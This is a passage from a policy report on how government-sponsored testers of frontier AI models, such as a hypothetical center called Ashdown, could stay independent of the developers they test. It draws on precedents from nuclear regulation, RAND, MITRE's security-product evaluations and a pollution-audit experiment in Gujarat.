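A standard Defense Department contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7000, requires contractors to get the contracting officer's written approval before releasing even unclassified information about their work. The clause exempts information that is already public and research that the officer has determined in writing to be fundamental. A general study of why safeguards fail might qualify as fundamental research, but a test of Quillon's unreleased model probably would not, because it would involve the company's confidential information.

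The Energy Department's laboratories usually have more freedom to publish unclassified science, but this would help least with the tests they are best at, such as those for nuclear weapons knowledge. Most results of such tests would be secret from the start, and outsiders could not tell whether an official had classified a paragraph to protect the country or to protect Quillon.

### What protects an FFRDC

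The Ashdown center would have some advantages over CAISSI. Its scientists work for the university, so the White House cannot dismiss them or move them to another office. Energy Department contracts normally require the department's approval before an operator replaces key personnel such as the laboratory's director, but the head of a ten-person AI testing group would rarely count as key personnel. Ashdown could have hired someone like Burns for that job without federal approval.

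A multi-year agreement also gives the center some stability. CAISSI had three leaders in about four months, counting Burns and the acting director. If the head of Ashdown's testing group left, the university could promote a colleague, and the sponsoring agreement would remain in force. The agreement protects the center as a whole, but it does not guarantee that the department will keep ordering AI tests or approve a particular report.

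The third protection is the operator's reputation. Ashdown has students, donors and faculty who would be angry to learn that it had agreed to suppress a safety finding. Its president could complain to the department, members of Congress or a newspaper without losing the job. An operator whose only large customer is the government would risk much more by complaining.

All three protections make it harder to punish the center than to punish CAISSI. They do less to get a report published, because an official could block one by withholding approval, without dismissing anyone.

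### Two reports that sponsors held back

The RAND Corporation ran into this problem with the Army, which sponsors its Arroyo Center. In the summer of 2005, after 18 months of research, RAND gave the Army a study of the planning for postwar Iraq. It supplied both a secret version and an unclassified one, hoping to inform public debate. The study criticized the White House, the Defense Department and other agencies.

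The Army did not release the study. The New York Times obtained a draft and reported the story in February 2008, in *Army Buried Study Faulting Iraq Planning* (Gordon, 2008). The Army said that RAND's analysts had taken a broader view than it had wanted or asked for, and that some of their findings were therefore of limited use. RAND's spokesman said only that RAND tried to publish as much of its research as possible. Later that year, RAND published the study as *After Saddam*.

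RAND had every protection that Ashdown would have. Its analysts were not civil servants, it had worked with the Army for decades, and it had a strong reputation. The report still went unpublished for about three years, and it leaked before its release. A delay that long would make a report on an AI model useless to anyone deciding whether to use the model.

The other case, from the Energy Department, is closer to the worry about developers. Researchers at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, an FFRDC, found that stronger links between the eastern and western American power grids would save consumers billions of dollars and reduce the use of coal. One of them presented the results at a meeting in August 2018, with a department official in the audience. According to *How a Plan to Save the Power System Disappeared* (Fairley, 2020), she alerted headquarters before he had finished speaking,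 and Trump appointees then blocked the study. The laboratory released a paper on it in October 2020, two months after Fairley's article.

In Fairley's account, officials acted because the findings were bad for coal, an industry the administration favored. Nobody from a coal company had to call the laboratory or even know about the study. Officials who want American AI companies to win could act the same way. This would help a developer as much as a successful bribe would, but the conflict-of-interest rules for operators would not cover such interference, because neither the laboratory nor its staff would have a conflict.

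Fairley reconstructed what had happened from interviews with insiders and more than 900 pages of documents, many of them emails that the government had released under the Freedom of Information Act. Nobody outside government has comparable records about CAISI's pause. An FFRDC might leave better records, since its operator is separate from the sponsor and keeps its own copies of letters and contract changes. Those copies are not automatically public, though, so the operator would have to release them voluntarily or a congressional committee would have to demand them.

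These cases show that a sponsor can stop publication at a respected center without breaking up the center or replacing its operator. They do not show how often sponsors suppress reports, since cases that reach a newspaper are likely to be unusual. Many FFRDC reports criticize government programs and appear on time.

A sponsor could reduce the danger by giving up some of its control in advance. The Energy Department and Ashdown could agree to give officials 30 days to remove classified information or company secrets from a report. Officials would have to explain each deletion in writing and could not change the conclusions. If they missed the deadline, Ashdown could publish anything that isn't classified or confidential. The department could make the same promise to CAISSI's staff, but that would be an internal policy, which a later administration could cancel with a memo. To escape a contract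 clause, the administration would have to get Ashdown's consent or end the work.

Testing by two governments offers another safeguard. The White House can tell CAISSI not to publish, but it has no authority over the British institute, which took part in the Kimi K3 assessment and has run its own tests of GPT-5.5. If both institutes found a flaw, an American official who wanted to hide it would need Britain's cooperation. The British government might agree, since it wants good relations with Washington and the developers.

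## What has kept testers neutral in other industries?

Testers in other industries have also depended on the companies they test, and some of the remedies are decades old. Nuclear power is the closest case, because its American regulator hires the same national laboratories that now test AI.

### Nuclear laboratories that work for both sides

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors and other commercial uses of radioactive material. It needs outside experts on subjects such as how reactor fuel behaves, and many of them work at Energy Department laboratories. Those laboratories, or the organizations that run them, sometimes also work for companies the NRC regulates.

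Congress addressed this problem in 1978 by adding section 170A to the Atomic Energy Act. According to FindLaw's text of the section, anyone seeking a research, evaluation or advisory contract with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must first give it all relevant information about a possible conflict of interest. The NRC may normally sign only if it finds that a conflict is unlikely or that conditions in the contract have avoided it. If the conflict cannot be avoided, the NRC may sign only if doing so is in the best interests of the United States and the contract includes conditions that reduce the conflict.

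Section 170A requires the contractor to disclose possible conflicts of interest, whereas under the general rules in subpart 9.5 a contracting officer might never learn of Quillon's robotics grant. Under a version of section 170A for AI, Ashdown would have to report the grant before it signed, and the Energy Department would have to make a finding about it.

The NRC's *Subpart 2009.5* adds worked examples about an imaginary ABC Corp. Several of them would go badly for Ashdown:

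- One division of ABC wants to review license applications for the NRC while another division does similar work for an applicant. The NRC would refuse, because its conflict rules apply to the whole company and not to separate divisions.
- ABC has a $100 million contract to build a turbine hall at a reactor site and wants a $75,000 contract to join an NRC inspection there. The inspection has nothing to do with the turbines, but the NRC would normally refuse because ABC might feel financial loyalty to the utility.
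- ABC has analyzed leaks at one of a utility's sites for the NRC. It must wait a year before it does the same analysis for the utility at another site.

If the biosecurity test were worth $500,000, Quillon's $12 million grant would closely resemble the turbine contract. Ashdown could not rely on its reputation for resisting temptation, because the regulation treats that as irrelevant. The NRC is more lenient when its own contract is much the larger of the two. It would let ABC, near the end of a $5 million NRC contract, seek a $100,000 job moving a utility's spent fuel, because the job is in a different field and the sum is comparatively small.

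The NRC may waive these rules only for vital work that no contractor without a conflict can do satisfactorily, and only if it can neutralize the conflict through supervision or contract terms. It must also put the waiver papers in its public document room, which subpart 9.5 does not require of other agencies.

But the regulation does not cover agreements with other government agencies, and the NRC orders laboratory work under a separate directive. Under that directive's version in NRC (2017), the agency's top staff official approves any conflict-of-interest waivers for laboratories.

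In the late 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worried that it might run out of neutral experts, because it was considering whether to regulate Energy Department sites and the department's laboratories were expanding into commercial work. NRC staff asked companies and universities whether they could replace the laboratories in 28 technical areas, and 72 replied. Travers (1999), in *Organizational Conflict of Interest Regarding Department of Energy Laboratories*, reported that no replacement was available in four areas, including fire protection and fuel behavior. In seven others, every capable candidate had a potential conflict of interest.

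The NRC had one alternative when a laboratory had a significant conflict over a review of spent nuclear fuel. It gave the work to its own FFRDC, the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses. This is an encouraging precedent for a center devoted to AI testing, although the nuclear center's charter limited what other work it could do.

At least three commissioners wanted to ask Congress for more flexibility if the number of waivers rose noticeably, according to votes published by the NRC (1999). Congress granted some flexibility in 2005, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Conflicts of interest relating to contracts and other arrangements* (2017). The NRC may now hire the Energy Department, or the operator of an Energy Department facility, despite a conflict that the NRC cannot mitigate, if it finds adequate justification. With any other contractor, it must still take steps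 to reduce the conflict.

The NRC seems to waive its rules for the laboratories fairly rarely. In 2009 it had 186 agreements with them, worth about $365 million. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Management of Agreements with Department of Energy Laboratories* (2010) sampled 37 files and found potential conflicts in six, three of which had waivers. The audit concluded that the agency was complying with section 170A.

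But the auditors checked how staff handled conflicts, not whether the laboratories' advice was biased. In 32 of 38 written justifications for using a laboratory, they also found no sign that anyone had considered a commercial firm. Without looking for alternatives, an agency cannot know whether it needs to use a laboratory that has a conflict.

A similar law for AI would probably be weakest for the most important tests. An agency could easily avoid a tester with a conflict for routine tests, but officials would be tempted to use an exception for almost every test involving nuclear secrets.

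### A conflict that came out at a public meeting

Disclosure rules also depend on contractors to notice their own conflicts and report them honestly. In 1992 the NRC hired Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a large engineering and technology company, to help it decide when slightly radioactive material from nuclear sites would be safe to recycle and sell. SAIC promised to avoid work that might create a conflict, certified that it had none, and agreed to report any that arose.

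According to the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), from 1997 SAIC was also a subcontractor to British Nuclear Fuels, which was cleaning up an Energy Department site in Tennessee and planned to sell material recycled from it. In 1999 SAIC analyzed the costs and benefits of recycling for Bechtel Jacobs, another company at the site. One of SAIC's vice presidents worked on the NRC project while he sat on the board of a trade association that wanted national standards for recycling radioactive metal.

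The NRC learned of the problem in October 1999, when a member of the public raised it at an open meeting. The agency asked SAIC about its other contracts, decided that the company had put itself in potentially conflicting roles, and stopped the work.

SAIC argued that it had reasonably seen no conflict, because the NRC did not license work at Energy Department sites. The court thought the evidence could support this, but also the opposite conclusion, since several employees knew the NRC's rules would apply to the metal once it went on sale. Ashdown could make a similar argument about its robotics grant, and might sincerely believe it.

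The government sued under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly submits false claims for payment. SAIC's invoices described its work accurately and did not mention conflicts. The D.C. Circuit held that the invoices could still be false if SAIC had knowingly hidden its failure to meet a requirement that mattered to the government's decision to pay. It compared the case to a supplier that delivers 87-octane gasoline under a contract for 91-octane and bills for the right number of gallons. The Supreme Court took a broadly similar view in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* in 2016, but stressed that the test of whether a requirement matters is demanding.

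A jury had put the government's losses from the false claims at almost $2 million. The trial court tripled that sum and added penalties, for a judgment of about $6.5 million. The appeals court ordered a new trial on the false claims. One of its objections was that the trial judge had let jurors combine what different employees knew. That objection could matter a lot at a university. If Ashdown's grants office knew about Quillon's money and the FFRDC's lawyers, unaware of it, certified that there was no conflict, perhaps nobody would have knowingly lied.

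SAIC paid $1.5 million to settle, with no finding of liability for false claims, according to the Justice Department's *Science Applications International Corporation Agrees to Pay $1.5 Million*. It settled in 2014, about a decade after the government sued. The appeals court left in place the finding that SAIC had broken its contract, but the jury had awarded only $78 for it.

The case shows that the government will pursue a hidden conflict for years. It also shows how much detecting one depends on luck, because the NRC might not have found out if the member of the public had stayed home. Tests of unreleased AI models take place in private, so outsiders have even less chance of noticing a conflict.

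### MITRE's tests of security software

MITRE, which operates several FFRDCs, has tested commercial security products since 2018 in its ATT&CK Evaluations, named after MITRE's public catalog of hackers' methods. The tests are not FFRDC work, and for most of their history MITRE ran them through a separate non-profit foundation, MITRE Engenuity.

Security companies pay a fee to take part in MITRE's product tests. MITRE's staff imitate a known hacking group on a test network and record which of their steps each product detects or blocks. MITRE publishes the results for every participant but doesn't give overall scores or name a winner.

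MITRE says it doesn't rank products because customers have different needs. A bank with 50 security analysts may want a product that reports every suspicious event, while a dentist's office may want one that sends three alerts a week. The policy also spares MITRE from telling a company that paid for testing that it came last. But companies rank themselves in their marketing, and several have claimed to lead the same round by counting the results in different ways.

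In 2025 Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations. All three said they wanted to focus on developing their products. Preparing for the tests takes a lot of engineers' time, and a company that has already done well gains little from doing well again. There is little reason to think the companies feared the results, since SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks had both advertised perfect detection scores in the 2024 round.

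Eleven companies remained when MITRE published the results in December 2025, down from 19 a year earlier. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, told Infosecurity Magazine that MITRE planned to revive a forum where vendors could discuss the tests. The forum could make the tests more realistic, but it could also reward the companies that left by giving them more say over the next round.

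MITRE's published data makes crude favoritism difficult, because anyone can see how each product did at each step. But some of the program's best-known participants still left. An AI tester that relied on voluntary fees would face the same problem. Quillon could skip the next year's testing after a harsh report and give its focus on products as the reason, without complaining about the report.

### Random auditors in Gujarat

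The best experimental evidence on neutral testing comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required many polluting factories to have private auditors measure their emissions and report to the pollution regulator. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to try a different system in 2009 and 2010. They published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The experiment covered 473 factories, and they randomly chose about half of them for the new system, which had several parts:

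- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, whatever they reported.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of about a fifth of the measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in their smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors made up plausible numbers.

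Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the new arrangements changed the auditors' behavior rather than just bringing in more honest auditors.

The factories also polluted less once they expected truthful reports. Their emissions fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the usual differences between factories, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

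The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. The fixed fee was also higher than factories had usually paid, so some auditors may have been more accurate simply because they could afford to do the work properly.

One of the more serious differences is that the result of an AI test can depend on how long the tester spends finding a way past the model's safeguards. Two competent testers can therefore get very different results from one model, whereas technicians measuring the dust from a smokestack on the same day should get similar readings. If a back-check paid AI testers for agreeing with each other, it might discourage the extra effort that finds a dangerous ability.

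Frontier developers can also refuse an audit, whereas the factories in Gujarat could not, and the regulator could order those factories to close. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and plenty of auditors to assign to them. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the specialized non-profits and government institutes that test frontier models for safety have only a few hundred full-time staff between them.

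### What the AI proposals say about conflicts

The proposal closest to the Gujarat system is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Under it, a new federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers, who would pay a fee into the system. One of the main purposes of the design is to prevent conflicts of interest by stopping developers from choosing their auditors or threatening to hire others.

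The weakness of the fee is that it would be voluntary, so developers could stop taking part, as some security companies did with MITRE's tests. The government would have to offer developers something they could not easily get elsewhere, such as access to federal contracts.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* supports a related scheme in which companies volunteer for checks by licensed private organizations and get a trusted label and "legal clarity" in return. These benefits might persuade more developers to join, but they would also make an easy test more valuable to them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

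The clearinghouse would still be exposed to political pressure. Its proposers want private auditors to do the testing because, they argue, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body, and a White House that disliked a developer might try to influence which auditor that developer got.

The Federation of American Scientists says less about conflicts in its earlier proposal for a National AI Laboratory. It repeats the FAR's requirements that an FFRDC be free of organizational conflicts and disclose its affairs to its sponsor, and it suggests that NIST's testing institute, then called CAISI, could evaluate the laboratory's work. It sets no limits on gifts of computing credits, staff ownership of developers' shares, or how soon staff may join a developer. It also discusses a separate foundation to raise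 philanthropic and private money for NIST, but doesn't address whether AI companies could donate.

These gaps are understandable in a proposal that is mainly about recruiting good researchers, but the Commerce Department would have to fill them before choosing an operator for the laboratory. One possible operator the proposal suggests is a non-profit devoted to AI measurement, which might already have contracts with developers.

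A third memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), places more trust in FFRDCs. It recommends that the Defense Department appoint some of its FFRDCs as independent assessors under Executive Order 14409. The order currently lets the NSA's director both set the standard for covered frontier models and decide which models meet it. The memo argues that because the centers' sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, they do not rely on developers' money and so have no stake in the result.

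This argument is good for the centers' own budgets but weaker for their operators. The memo's candidates include centers run by MITRE and MIT. Microsoft, which develops AI models, has paid MITRE fees for product tests. MIT belongs to a group of universities that OpenAI supports with grants and computing credits. Neither tie has to disqualify a center, but the contract should address both.

A sponsor could write stronger terms into an FFRDC's sponsoring agreement or into its instructions for a particular test, but each term would reduce access, skill or speed.

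### No developer money for testing

The Energy Department could bar the Ashdown center from accepting money, equipment or computing credits from any company whose models it tests. The center could still accept free use of the model it is testing, because otherwise Quillon would be charging the government to inspect its product.

An FFRDC can avoid financial dependence on the companies it tests more easily than a private evaluator can. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors in other fields often have to limit a single client to 10% or 15% of their annual fees, and that AI auditors might struggle to meet such a limit because they have so few possible clients. An FFRDC gets nearly all its money from the government, so it could accept a limit of zero on fees from the companies it tests.

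The main drawback is that the government would have to pay for everything. The Federation of American Scientists expects evaluation and experiments on existing models to need millions of dollars' worth of computing a year. If Congress did not provide the money, the center would run fewer tests or take longer to finish them. It might also have to leave a joint project with Quillon that would have taught its staff a lot about how large models work.

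Industry money does less harm if the companies cannot withhold it. The NRC gets most of its budget from fees that the law requires its licensees to pay, so a utility cannot cut its payments after a tough inspection. Brundage and colleagues list several ways to fund AI testing similarly, including a levy on the industry, a pool run by a regulator, and payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. They do not recommend one because there is little evidence about which works best. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a shared fund run by an independent non-profit, with advice from industry and civil society. Any of these would be better than a direct payment from Quillon to Ashdown, but a voluntary fund would still shrink if the companies disliked the results.

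### Assignment by someone else

Quillon does not formally choose its tester when the Energy Department orders a test, but it can approach a friendly laboratory with a joint project, which the department then approves. To prevent this, the department could have NIST or a clearinghouse keep a list of qualified testers, remove those with ties to the developer, and pick one of the rest at random.

A random draw would match tests to laboratories' skills less well, and might give a biology test to a laboratory that is better at physics. For some subjects the list would have only one or two names, as the NRC found in the 1990s, and removing everyone with a tie to the developer might leave none. Random assignment therefore suits common tests, such as those for hacking ability, better than tests that need rare expertise or classified information.

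Where there is no choice of tester, back-checks would help more. A second team could repeat a fifth of the Ashdown center's test, chosen at random after the center had finished. The second team should explain any large difference between its results and the center's, but it should not be paid for matching them, for the same reason that the Gujarat bonus is a poor fit for AI. If the second team got dangerous answers where the center got none, the department would want to know whether the center had tried hard enough.

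Back-checks take time, and a developer may give testers only a few weeks with an unreleased model. If Quillon gave the government 30 days, the center might have to finish in 23 to leave the second team a week. Quillon would also have to trust two organizations with its model instead of one.

### Public agreements

The Energy Department could require the center to publish its agreement with Quillon and a list of every payment, gift and discount that any part of Ashdown has received from the company in the past three years. Officials could remove technical secrets first. An outsider who knew of a missing payment could then report it, much as the member of the public did at the NRC's meeting.

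Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers usually negotiate confidential terms with each evaluator, and that the public sometimes does not learn the evaluator's name. OpenAI, however, has published excerpts from its testing agreements. Brundage and colleagues accept that the detailed scope of an audit should often stay private. Readers still need to know who did the work, when, why and how.

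This term would be less of a burden than the others. It would add a few days of legal review and would not exclude any experts. Quillon might offer less access if its competitors could see what it had agreed to, but it might also offer more. If the agreements showed that a competitor had given testers six weeks with its model, Quillon might be embarrassed to offer four days.

A public list would be harder for Ashdown than for Quillon, because universities often have no single office that knows about every grant, gift and consulting contract. The department should make one named official responsible for collecting this information and certifying it before each test. That would also make it harder for the university to argue, after a problem emerged, that no one person had known enough.

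### A fixed right to publish

Testers need to show a developer a draft, because they may have misunderstood how its model works or included something that would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies set opportunities to correct errors and respond to findings, and recording their objections. The company should not be able to change the conclusions.

A contract with Quillon, for example, could give the company 15 working days to mark confidential details and factual mistakes. The center would decide whether it agreed about the mistakes and, where it disagreed, would print Quillon's reply. An arbitrator named in advance would settle disputes over confidential details within another ten days. If Quillon missed the deadline, the center could publish.

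Making results public could reduce testers' access to early models. A developer that can keep a bad result private risks little by letting testers examine an early model. If it knows the result will be public, it may wait until it has fixed the obvious problems or offer only the finished product. One compromise is to delay the report until the model's release, which gives Quillon time to fix a flaw and still lets customers learn how the model did. The contract would also need a final date for publishing the report, because a company can use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it.

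Some results would have to stay secret under any contract. A report that explained how to get pathogen instructions from a model would be dangerous to publish before the developer had fixed the problem, and the government would classify most findings about nuclear weapons. The contract could guarantee that the full report on such results goes to a congressional committee and a second agency, so that the sponsor and Quillon are not its only readers.

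### No dual roles

Following the NRC's example, the department could bar Ashdown from doing related work for Quillon during the test and for a year afterwards. It could apply the rule to the whole university, and to unrelated work if the sums were large compared with the value of the test. Ashdown would then have to choose between the robotics grant and the test.

Many operators would choose the grant. A strict bar on laboratories that buy from developers or share research with them would exclude even more testers. If the department applied the bar to whole laboratories, the Genesis Mission would disqualify all of them from testing models by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

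A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit. The people who test Quillon's model, and the managers who approve their report, should have no part in buying or running Quillon's products or in negotiating research projects with the company. The department could allow exceptions under the conditions the NRC applies to contractors: the work is vital, nobody else can do it satisfactorily, someone can supervise it closely, and the public can read the reasons for the exception.

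The same problem arises with individuals, since the people who understand Quillon's models best may have worked there recently. Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a long waiting period would exclude too many experts, recent employees could do narrow technical tasks while somebody else leads the audit. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company and require everyone else involved to disclose theirs. An engineer who had just left Quillon could then explain how its safeguards work without deciding whether they are good enough.

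A new FFRDC that only tested AI could avoid most dual roles from the start, as the NRC's waste center partly did. None of its scientists would need Quillon's chatbot for their own research. But the Federation of American Scientists notes that recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up after the first announcement, and frontier developers would release several new models in that time. The center would also start without the laboratories' weapons scientists and secure facilities, and might have to borrow them.

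### What a broken promise should cost

These terms would do little good if Ashdown could break them for $78. A court normally awards damages for the harm a breach causes, and it would be hard to estimate the harm from a conflict that may or may not have changed a safety report. The contract should therefore set the penalty in advance. Ashdown could agree to repay the full cost of any test for which it concealed a payment from the developer, and to receive no more AI tests for two years.

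The contract should also state that the department would not pay for a test by a center with an undisclosed conflict. According to the D.C. Circuit, a false-claims case does not require such wording, but the wording may be decisive evidence that the requirement mattered. It would be less useful against an honest mistake, because the government must prove that the contractor acted knowingly.

A penalty on Ashdown would not deter Quillon, which could offer the money and lose nothing if someone found out. The testing agreement could also require the company to report its payments to the operator. The department would then see any mismatch between the company's list and the operator's before the test began.
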